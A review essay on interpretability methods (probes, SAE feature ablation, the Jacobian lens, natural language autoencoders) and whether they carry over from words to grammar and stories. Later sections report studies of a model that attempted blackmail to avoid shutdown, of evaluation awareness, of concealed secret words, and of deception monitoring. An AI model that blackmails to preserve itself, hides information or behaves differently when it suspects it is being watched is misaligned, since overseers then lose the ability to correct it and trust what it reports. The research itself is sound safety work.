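Some concepts are broader than a single word but less than a plot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) studied two that the linguist George Lakoff uses to explain political attitudes. In the "strict father" frame, authority rests on discipline, and in the "nurturing parent" frame it rests on care. A story can fit either frame without naming it. For example, in one of the generated texts, a father growls at his daughter for being late to dinner and threatens to ground her for a month.

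The study contains two experiments on the internal activations of Llama-3-8B. The first traced how the model completes "In the 'strict father' frame, misbehavior is met with", where the expected answer is "punishment". Asghari and Nenno replaced the tokens of the frame's name with random noise, so that the model no longer gave this answer, and then restored the original activation at one token and one layer at a time. The answer returned when they restored activations at the last token of the name in early layers or at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Activations in those places are therefore sufficient to produce the answer.

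In the second experiment, the researchers trained probes at layer 17 to recognise texts that evoke a frame, and limited each probe to one of the activation's 4,096 numbers. On new texts, the probes reached F-scores of 0.81 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent, where 1 is perfect. But each probe had only about 78 texts, 16 of them for testing, so misclassifying one more text lowers accuracy by about six points. The researchers had removed the words "strict" and "nurturing", but every strict-father text contained the word "father". They also warn that the probes may still have detected simpler cues such as punishment or care.

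Neither experiment tests whether the model uses what the probe found. The tracing examines the frame's name in a question about its definition, while the probe examines stories in which the name doesn't appear. Connecting them would require changing that one number while the model writes or judges a story and seeing whether the story's fathers become less strict. Asghari and Nenno leave this to future research.

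### Selecting components by narrativity

Liu and colleagues did carry out such a test for stories, in October 2026. They measured narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5:

narrativity = (agency + event sequence + world building) / 3

Agency is high when a passage stays with one or two characters who act and experience things. Event sequence is high when a reader can easily put "then" between the events. World building is high when a reader can imagine being there, even if the passage describes little. A courtroom drama and a fairy tale can both score 5 on all three, so these scores don't distinguish kinds of story.

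Human raters had scored 394 short passages from 18 genres for narrativity, and language models scored 13,530 more. Liu and colleagues used the model-scored passages to choose components and kept the human-scored ones for testing. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the strength of every attention head, MLP neuron and SAE feature over the tokens of each passage. They selected the components whose average strength had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the narrativity scores.

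They then removed all the selected components of one type together. For SAE features, this means subtracting their contributions from the activation at every layer:

h′ = h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ its direction. For each of the 394 passages they measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. If the components matter for stories in particular, this increase in prediction loss should be larger for passages with higher narrativity. The last two columns give that correlation.

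| Model | Components | Number removed | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Heads | 2 | −.01 | .06 |
| GPT-2 Small | Neurons | 2,534 | .84 | −.04 |
| GPT-2 Small | SAE features | 695 | .83 | .01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Heads | 3 | .13 | −.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons | 3,470 | .65 | .02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE features | 2,529 | .86 | .07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads | 28 | .27 | −.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 4,157 | .65 | .01 |
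| Llama-3.1-8B | SAE features | 1,211 | .84 | .04 |

The correlations for features are very high, and they hold on passages that weren't used to select the features. So the models do use these features, and use them more in story-like text. However, the pattern is partly a result of how Liu and colleagues chose the features, which are the ones that are stronger in narrative passages. Ablation subtracts each feature in proportion to its strength, so it removes more from a fairy tale than from a legal text. A feature for past-tense verbs or quotation marks could pass the same test.

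The range of genres adds to this problem. Legal texts had an average narrativity of 1.4 and fables 4.5, so any feature that separates the two will correlate with narrativity. Within genres, the typical correlation between a selected feature and narrativity was only 0.27 to 0.29. Some of the decline occurs because texts of the same genre differ less in narrativity. Random features had a correlation of zero, so the selected features evidently respond to something besides genre, but more weakly than the headline figures suggest.

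### What the models write without them

Liu and colleagues next gave Gemma and Llama 900 prompts for stories or explanations about 90 topics. Two other language models rated the results. Removing the selected features lowered Llama's average scores by 1.53 for agency, 1.20 for event sequence and 1.03 for world building. Removing random features lowered them by at most 0.11. Gemma's scores fell by 1.27 to 1.86 without the selected features and by 0.36 to 0.44 without random ones. Removing the selected neurons had a smaller effect, and removing the selected heads had about the same effect as removing random heads.

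Some of the damaged output was barely text, and Llama sometimes gave replies such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance." The drop was about as large when Liu and colleagues excluded very short and repetitive outputs, though this left fewer than a fifth of the prompts. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, at least two of the three found the story written without random features more story-like than the one written without the selected features.

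The three dimensions of narrativity were much harder to separate. Liu and colleagues assigned each feature to the dimension it correlated with most and removed one group at a time. These are the changes in Llama's scores when it was asked for a story:

| Features removed | Agency | Event sequence | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequence (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
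| World building (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features did the most damage to all three dimensions, including event sequence. If the dimensions were separate in the model, the largest drop in each column would be on the diagonal, where a dimension's own features are removed. The groups are of similar size in Llama, so the number of features can't explain the larger effect of the agency features. Removing the world building features had no special effect on world building.

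An example makes the role of the agency features clearer. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about someone who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. Without the event features, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to ride to the park, but nothing happens. Removing the agency features seems to have switched the model from telling a story to giving instructions. The features therefore matter for the choice between kinds of writing, which is closer to genre than to a narrative schema. This result is not evidence against Benzon's claim that a story's structure has to be described at a higher level.

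The benchmark results suggest that the selected features play a limited role in understanding stories. In one test, the model chooses the sensible ending for a four-sentence story. Removing the features lowered Gemma's accuracy in English from 82.7% to 71.1% and Llama's from 85.0% to 77.9%, while random removals lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 0.7 points, respectively. Both models stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing, so most of their ability to judge an ending does not depend on these features. The features were selected using only English passages, but removing them also lowered Gemma's accuracy in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. Llama's accuracy in those languages did not fall significantly more than with random removals.

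On questions about personal narratives, the selected features lowered Gemma's score by 2.8 points more than random ones did, and Llama's by 1.6 points more. On science questions, which involve no stories and served as a comparison, the selected features did no more harm than random ones, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the other results. Liu and colleagues had also suggested that models might use the same features to invent plausible falsehoods, since understanding a story and inventing a falsehood both involve filling gaps in an account. Three tests of this idea gave mixed results.

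### Features for full stops

Some of the features most correlated with narrativity have descriptions unrelated to stories. One in Gemma, labelled "punctuation and sentence endings", had a correlation of 0.86. A similar one in Llama reached 0.81, and one in GPT-2 for full stops and commas reached 0.72. Gemma has several such features, which fall under different dimensions: "punctuation marks and sentence endings" under agency, "end punctuation in sentences" under event sequence, and "punctuation and sentence-ending cues" under world building.

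Sentence length may explain these correlations. Each passage in the dataset has five sentences, and the researchers averaged a feature's strength over all tokens. A feature with a strength of 6 at every full stop and 0 elsewhere would average 5 × 6 / 60 = 0.5 in a story with five short sentences and 60 tokens, but only 0.15 in a legal text with five long sentences and 200 tokens. The feature would appear to track narrativity, although the averages differ only because the story has shorter sentences.

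A feature that is active only at full stops could still depend on what the sentence said. A full stop is the first token at which the model has the whole sentence, so its activation is a natural place for a summary. Automatic descriptions would probably miss this, because they are based on the tokens where a feature is strong. Comparing the feature's strength only at full stops, in passages of high and low narrativity, would show whether it depends on the sentence's content or just marks the full stop.

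The word "action" appears in 23% of the descriptions and "emotional" in 12%. A classifier that saw only a feature's description could identify its dimension with an F-score of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for chance. Some of the features do seem, then, to concern what happens in a story and to whom. But Liu and colleagues removed hundreds of features at once, so it is unknown whether these features or the punctuation features caused the damage.

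### What a random control rules out

All the removal experiments above compare removing the selected components with removing random ones. This rules out the possibility that removing any set of that many components would have had the same effect. But the comparison is only as good as the match between the two sets, and matching their number is often not enough.

The random set was too destructive a control for directions in BERT, but it is likely to be too mild for SAE features, because most features are inactive at any given token. The SAEs for GPT-2 have about 32,000 features at each of 12 layers, and exactly 32 are active per layer, or 384 per token. A random set of 695 features is about 0.18% of the total, so it contains on average 0.7 active features per token, and at many tokens ablating it removes nothing. The selected features must be active in a large share of the passages, because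 their strength follows narrativity closely. In Gemma, where more features are active, a random set should contain about 15 of some 2,600 active features per token, and removing it visibly affected the writing.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match their random sets to the selected ones by layer or by size of contribution. Both differences could affect the results. A fairer comparison would draw random features from the same layers as the selected ones and choose them so that removing them changes the activations by the same amount.

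Comparing the selected components with even a perfectly matched random set would not show which property the selected components represent. Random components have no property in common, so removing almost any set that shares one will do more specific damage. To show that narrativity is the relevant property, researchers would have to select a second set in the same way for a rival property, such as sentence length or informal style, and show that removing it harms stories less. After removing part of speech from BERT, Elazar and colleagues used a different safeguard, giving the correct tags back as additional input and retraining the output step. Accuracy on the 45 tags then rose from 12.3% to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing tags caused much of the damage, although the retraining may have helped as well.

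Neither safeguard is easy to apply to narrative schemas, which have no agreed labels to give back. A removal test could instead use pairs of stories that contain the same words but differ in who committed the crime. In both stories the law would punish the right person, and the model would read up to "the jury convicted" and choose between the two names. If ablating a component makes the model choose the wrong name while it still predicts a name, the component helps to track who did what. Removing a feature for punctuation, vocabulary or genre should affect both stories equally. De Langis and colleagues already have closely matched stories for their incoherence probes, and researchers could ablate the directions those probes found in the same way.

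## How far methods that work on words carry over to grammar and stories

When researchers report that an interpretability method generalises, they can mean quite different things. Take a linear probe that reliably detects plural nouns, and suppose someone applies the same procedure to stories about prosecutions. There are three claims they might go on to make:

- The method runs on stories. It accepts their activations and returns a score.
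- It finds the same kind of object. Just as many nouns share a direction for "plural", many differently worded stories share a direction for "prosecution".
- Its result holds on new material. A probe trained on newspaper reports still works on folk tales, or on the same reports in Turkish.

A linear probe can be trained on any lists of numbers with labels attached, so the fact that a method runs on grammar or stories is very weak evidence that it works there. The ambition probe returned a value at every word of every story, even in scenes that had nothing to do with ambition.

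A method can also pass one of the other two tests and fail the other. A genre probe might work well on new texts but detect a style of writing instead of a kind of plot. Temporal SAEs process whole passages and their slow features are stable, but those features mostly track topic. Conversely, a feature might represent the right concept in English but be inactive in French.

A method's findings can even depend on which token the researcher reads. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) analysed activations at the full stop of complex sentences. A description based on each word's place in the sequence fitted them much better than one based on syntax, and training the readout on a syntactic task made no real difference. In some of the paper's other experiments, the syntactic description fitted better. Someone who read only the full stops might conclude that the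 model represents little syntax, even though the method worked as intended.

| | Particular word | Part of speech and other grammar | Narrative schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of text | One token or a few | One word in its sentence, or two words that must agree | Many sentences |
| Readout position | The word's last token | The word itself, or the token just before a verb that must agree with it | No agreed position; researchers have used the last token, an average and the end of each sentence |
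| Source of labels | The text itself | Treebanks, and pairs of sentences that differ in one form | Raters, other language models, or stand-ins such as proverbs |
| Likely confound | Spelling | Word identity | Vocabulary, topic, genre, sentence length |
| Control needed | Nonwords and translations | Random tags for each word, and words left out of training | The same plot in new words, and a different plot in the same words |
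| Strongest causal test so far | Moving the output of a few attention heads into another prompt makes the model write "child" in Chinese | A direction learned in one language changes the choice of verb form in another | Removing features chosen for narrativity makes stories less story-like, but this does not isolate a schema |

### SAE features on 113 tasks

If the features an SAE finds match the model's own concepts, a probe that chooses among them should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead than one that starts from raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. Some tasks are close to the word level, such as detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Others involve judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, or whether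 a headline ran on the front page. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the probes use the activations at the last token.

For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

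Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would favour the SAEs. The researchers therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, and checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved test scores. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and test scores were slightly worse on average. SAE probes also didn't help when there were very few training examples or very unequal classes. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, logistic regression still did at least as well as SAE probes on average.

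They also tested the probes on altered material for eight tasks, and there the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. The clearest failure involved a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It ranked English sentences with the phrase above those without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64. The feature was not active on the French for "living room", and none of 15 other languages activated it as strongly as English did, so its description was accurate only for English. The shared features for number and gender show that some SAE features work across languages, but a short description isn't enough to identify them.

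SAEs looked most useful for finding errors in a dataset. On a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature for ungrammatical text scored only 0.76, but many of the sentences where it differed from the labels really were ungrammatical. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, so they don't consider this ability unique to SAEs.

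Another feature separated human texts from ChatGPT's with a score of 0.82, though it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Features for sentence endings were also among those selected for narrativity, so a feature that seems to detect stories could realistically be detecting punctuation instead.

For longer texts, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice between SAEs and raw activations. When SAE probes read only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won 19.6% of the time, but the baseline was still reading only the last token. The researchers then gave the baseline access to every token as well:

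score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v measures the concept, and q determines how much each token counts. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. This kind of probe would also be a sensible baseline for stories, where nobody knows in advance which tokens matter.

### Concepts that survive a change of format

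The living-room feature failed when the language changed. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, made such changes the definition of abstraction. A representation f of a concept is invariant if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every change t that preserves the concept, such as translating the prompt x or turning it into a multiple-choice question.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 a few examples of a relation, such as the antonyms "big" and "small", and then asked for one more. They compared two ways of extracting a vector for the relation, both of which add up the outputs of selected attention heads. A function vector uses the heads that, in activation patching, do most to restore the right answer to a scrambled prompt. A concept vector uses the three heads whose outputs are most alike for prompts that share a relation and least alike for prompts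 that don't.

Function vectors put English and French antonyms together but grouped all multiple-choice prompts by their format, regardless of the relation. Concept vectors did better, with an average similarity for the same concept of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

| Concept | Example | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | big → small | English, French, multiple choice | Largely invariant |
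| Category | table → furniture | English, Spanish, multiple choice | Largely invariant |
| Previous | Tuesday → Monday | Familiar lists, strings of letters, strings of words | No stable representation |
| Next | Monday → Tuesday | Familiar lists, strings of letters, strings of words | No stable representation |

In the string versions of the last two tasks, the model had to find the item just before or after a star. The vectors grouped these prompts by whether they used words or letters, and grouped the list prompts by familiar sequences such as the days of the week.

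Part of the success follows from how the researchers chose the three heads, which they picked for being similar across prompts with the same concept. Their causal test is better evidence. They wrote prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, so that either could complete the last item, and added a concept vector for antonyms. The vector steered the model towards antonyms even when it came from French or multiple-choice prompts, and did so more consistently than function vectors. However, the researchers had to amplify it tenfold, and its effect was much weaker in prompts without examples.

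The heads with the largest causal effect often didn't have the most abstract representations. Of the heads chosen by their causal effect on all three versions of the antonym task, 89% were also chosen using the English version alone. A component can therefore have a strong causal effect in one format without representing the concept in general.

The failure on "previous" and "next" matters for stories because a script includes an order of events. A model might encode that eating comes before paying the way it encodes that Monday comes before Tuesday, as one familiar sequence among many. A probe for the order of events in restaurants would then find nothing in an unfamiliar setting.

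### Predicting the activation from its labels

Probe accuracies are hard to compare between levels. A score of 95% on parts of speech and a score of 80% on story coherence come from tasks with different baselines, numbers of labels and kinds of errors. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the activation from many labels at once.

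The method is a regression. For each token, the researchers collect everything they want to compare, such as its part of speech, its depth in the sentence's syntactic tree and a vector for the word. They fit a linear map from these properties to the activation and measure the share of variation that it fails to explain:

U = (squared error of the prediction) / (total squared variation) = 1 − R²

They then remove one group of properties, refit the map and measure how much U rises. Suppose U is 0.40 with everything included, 0.43 without syntax and 0.52 without word vectors. Then only syntax can explain 3% of the variation in the activation, and only word vectors can explain another 12%. Both percentages are shares of the same total, so they can be compared directly.

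Predicting activations from features can give a different answer from decoding features from activations, as the speech model wav2vec2 shows. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet speaker identity accounted for little of what the activations contained, and speech sounds contributed more to predicting them.

For BERT, word vectors contributed more than syntax at every layer, and removing either always made the prediction worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information beyond what words alone explain. The larger contribution from words agrees with the decomposition of words that are both nouns and verbs, where the word effect was much larger than the class effect.

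The conclusion depends on how much information about each word its vector captures. These vectors had only 100 numbers each, and a linear classifier using them predicted a token's part of speech correctly just 62.8% of the time. Guessing each word's usual tag is far more accurate. Some of what the syntax labels added may therefore be information about the words that the vectors left out. A stricter test would give every frequent word its own label.

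Shen and colleagues also warn against ranking groups of properties that differ greatly in size. In the speech model, cutting the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to 57% of its original value, and cutting them to 10 reduced it to 29%. A narrative schema might be a single label for a whole text, so it would look unimportant next to 100 numbers per word almost regardless of how the model uses it.

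Nobody has yet used an encoding probe with story labels, but it would suit them well. A researcher could predict the model's activations from vocabulary, part of speech, topic and genre, and then see whether adding the schema improves the prediction. This would be a fairer test than checking whether a story probe beats chance but, like ordinary probing, it would not show whether the model uses the schema.

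### When nonsense labels score well

Some earlier work also mapped between word vectors and human labels, but took a good score as evidence of what the model knows. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to use this mapping and an analysis of attention to study how models form abstractions, such as the link between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They report that both methods failed when they tested the assumptions behind them.

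Analyses of attention assume that the activation at a word's position still represents that word in later layers. If so, strong attention from "Labradoodle" to "dog" could indicate that the model relates the two concepts. By the middle layers, however, activations had mixed information from several positions and no longer closely resembled the original word vectors. Attention diagrams still looked linguistically sensible when the researchers shuffled the word vectors or swapped positions, so a plausible diagram is poor evidence that the model relates two concepts.

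Later activations still contain information about the word at their position, since Li and Subramani's probes could often identify it even in the last layer. But it is wrong to assume that an activation represents only that word.

The other method predicts properties that people associate with a word, such as its appearance or category. Researchers who use it assume that a successful prediction shows that the model encodes the property. Abdelhalim and colleagues predicted three published sets of properties from BERT's word vectors, then repeated this with shuffled properties and with random numbers. They also predicted each set from itself, which gives the highest score the method can reach.

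| Set of properties | Real | Highest possible | Shuffled | Highest possible when shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F-score) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F-score) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder (correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but the real scores are about two and a half to three times as high. So the figures don't support the claim that the method detects no meaning. They do show that part of the score comes from how the properties are distributed, since the scores for shuffled labels should otherwise be close to the random ones.

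More worryingly, replacing each word's categories with random ones lowered the score on the McRae set only from 0.25 to 0.23, even though categories were what the researchers wanted to study. If categories make up a small part of the list, the score can't fall far whatever the vectors contain, but then a high overall score is weak evidence of abstraction.

The same check would be useful for stories. A researcher who predicts a long list of story properties should corrupt only the roles or the order of events and see whether the score drops. If the score barely changes, it probably depends on the other properties.

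### Reading activations as lists of words

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers two newer tools that don't need labels for the concept being studied. One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neuronpedia uses the *jacobian lens* collection, which contains ready-made lenses for specific models.

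The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. Imagine changing an activation hₗ slightly and recording how the last-layer activations at that token and all later ones change in response. The matrix J averages these effects over many positions and a thousand prompts. The readout is then

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jhₗ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W converts a last-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens. In a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

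In a published test of the lens on grammar, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared near the top of the readout for the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. The model had evidently used the category both times, but the readout showed it only when the model had to name it.

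An empty readout is therefore no evidence that a grammatical category is absent. Two other results support this. The SAE features that the lens directions capture poorly are mostly low-level, including many for syntax. Removing the ten most active lens directions at every token, across a range of layers, barely affected the model's ability to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but severely damaged its multi-step reasoning.

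The study also makes it harder to compare levels by how much of an activation they explain. The researchers split the vector for a concept, such as a country, into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variation, but replacing it with the same part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the remainder did so only 5% of the time. A small share of an activation can have most of the effect on an answer, so a small contribution in an encoding probe doesn't mean that a concept is unimportant.

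No published test has applied the lens to narrative schemas. In the closest case, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As the model read them, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival", and also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words that suggest an artificial scenario, the share of responses that explicitly called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is causal evidence about the model's assessment of a whole situation rather than a single word. But the researchers chose the words from readouts on the same six prompts they used for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that removing the same directions would work on new scenarios.

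A ranked list also omits how concepts are connected, as the researchers acknowledge. For the two bank robbery stories, one with Cole as the robber and the other with Reed, the lens might show "guilty", "police" and "prison" both times. It might also show "injustice" only for the story in which the wrong person is convicted, which would be easy to test. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* extends the lens to concepts that take several tokens to name, but these longer names still don't specify who did what.

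The lens may not suit every model either. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the lens with the older logit lens, which leaves out J. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. These models are much smaller and older than Sonnet 4.5, but the result is still a good reason to check the lens on each new model as well as on each new kind of concept.

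### Reading activations as sentences

The other tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), can in principle express roles and relations because it writes whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer V turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

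‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the text has to contain whatever the reconstructor needs. Both models begin by practising on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

The texts an NLA produces contain many false details, which makes them less suited to stories than they first appear. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, although the texts became more informative on five tests with known answers. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about particular people or quotations, but the particulars matter most for narrative schemas. An NLA may correctly describe a passage as a crime story and still get the culprit wrong.

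The training objective doesn't rule this out. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies the activation, much as a wrong but distinctive description can still pick out the right person. If the verbalizer always wrote "a king is betrayed" for a certain kind of passage, the reconstructor could learn to produce the right activation from that phrase, even if the passage contained no king. Rewording the texts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models do not seem to rely on a hidden code in the wording. But a false description remains false when it is reworded or translated, so this test doesn't address the objection.

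*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately instead of relying on the reconstruction score. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that training a verbalizer to fit a range of possible activations, rather than a single one, limited the growth of unsupported claims in three model families.

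The clearest tests of NLAs use single words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to models trained to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, they recovered the word from the difference between the model's activations and the original model's. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests for secret words, and for 58 concepts that the researchers inserted into the activations. It includes one test that is more abstract, in which a model invents a fact because a tool is broken and then doesn't admit it. The results of that test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare NLAs.

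Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one abstract property, whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being evaluated. Nobody can observe the correct answer, so they made changes that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. They compared evaluations with ordinary use, steered the model, and rewrote evaluations to be more realistic. The NLA's reports of suspicion rose and fell as predicted, even when the model rarely expressed suspicion in its responses. This is good evidence that the reports track something relevant, but it doesn't validate NLAs for other abstract concepts, since evaluations have recognisable formats and vocabulary that a plot may lack.

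### Testing a detector where it will be used

Companies already use such tools to look for signs of deception or suspicion that a model doesn't express. These concepts resemble stories more than words, because they depend on who knows what and on events spread over a long conversation. A detector that has passed tests on words may miss them or raise false alarms.

Changing the unit of text alone can make an accurate detector useless. In the study of suspicion, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the whole conversation if the text for any one of them suggested suspicion. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tokens is

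1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so it would wrongly flag 39% of conversations. The NLA did much better than this. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. But the researchers could establish this only by testing whole conversations, and a token-level error rate would not have been enough.

A detector can also work well for one concept and poorly for a closely related one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and tested it on collections of human judgements. The probe detected syntactic errors better than the model's own probabilities did, but the probabilities were more sensitive to implausible meanings. Anyone monitoring for faulty sentences would need to decide whether they mean syntactic errors or implausible meanings, and test for that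 problem.

Researchers should also decide the details of a test before they see its results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this when it tested the Jacobian lens on a model with a known tendency. It defined 22 groups of words and averaged their scores over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from earlier work rather than from its own labels. If the words and layers had been chosen after seeing the results, some combination would probably have appeared to work by chance.

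As with the bank robbery stories, tests for an abstract concept should include cases that share its vocabulary but not its structure. A detector meant to flag when a model plans to deceive its user should be tested on conversations in which the user plans to deceive someone else, the model explains how to recognise fraud, or a character in a story lies. It should also be tested on deception that involves no suspicious words. High accuracy on the single words "deceive" and "lie" would not predict the result of any of these tests.
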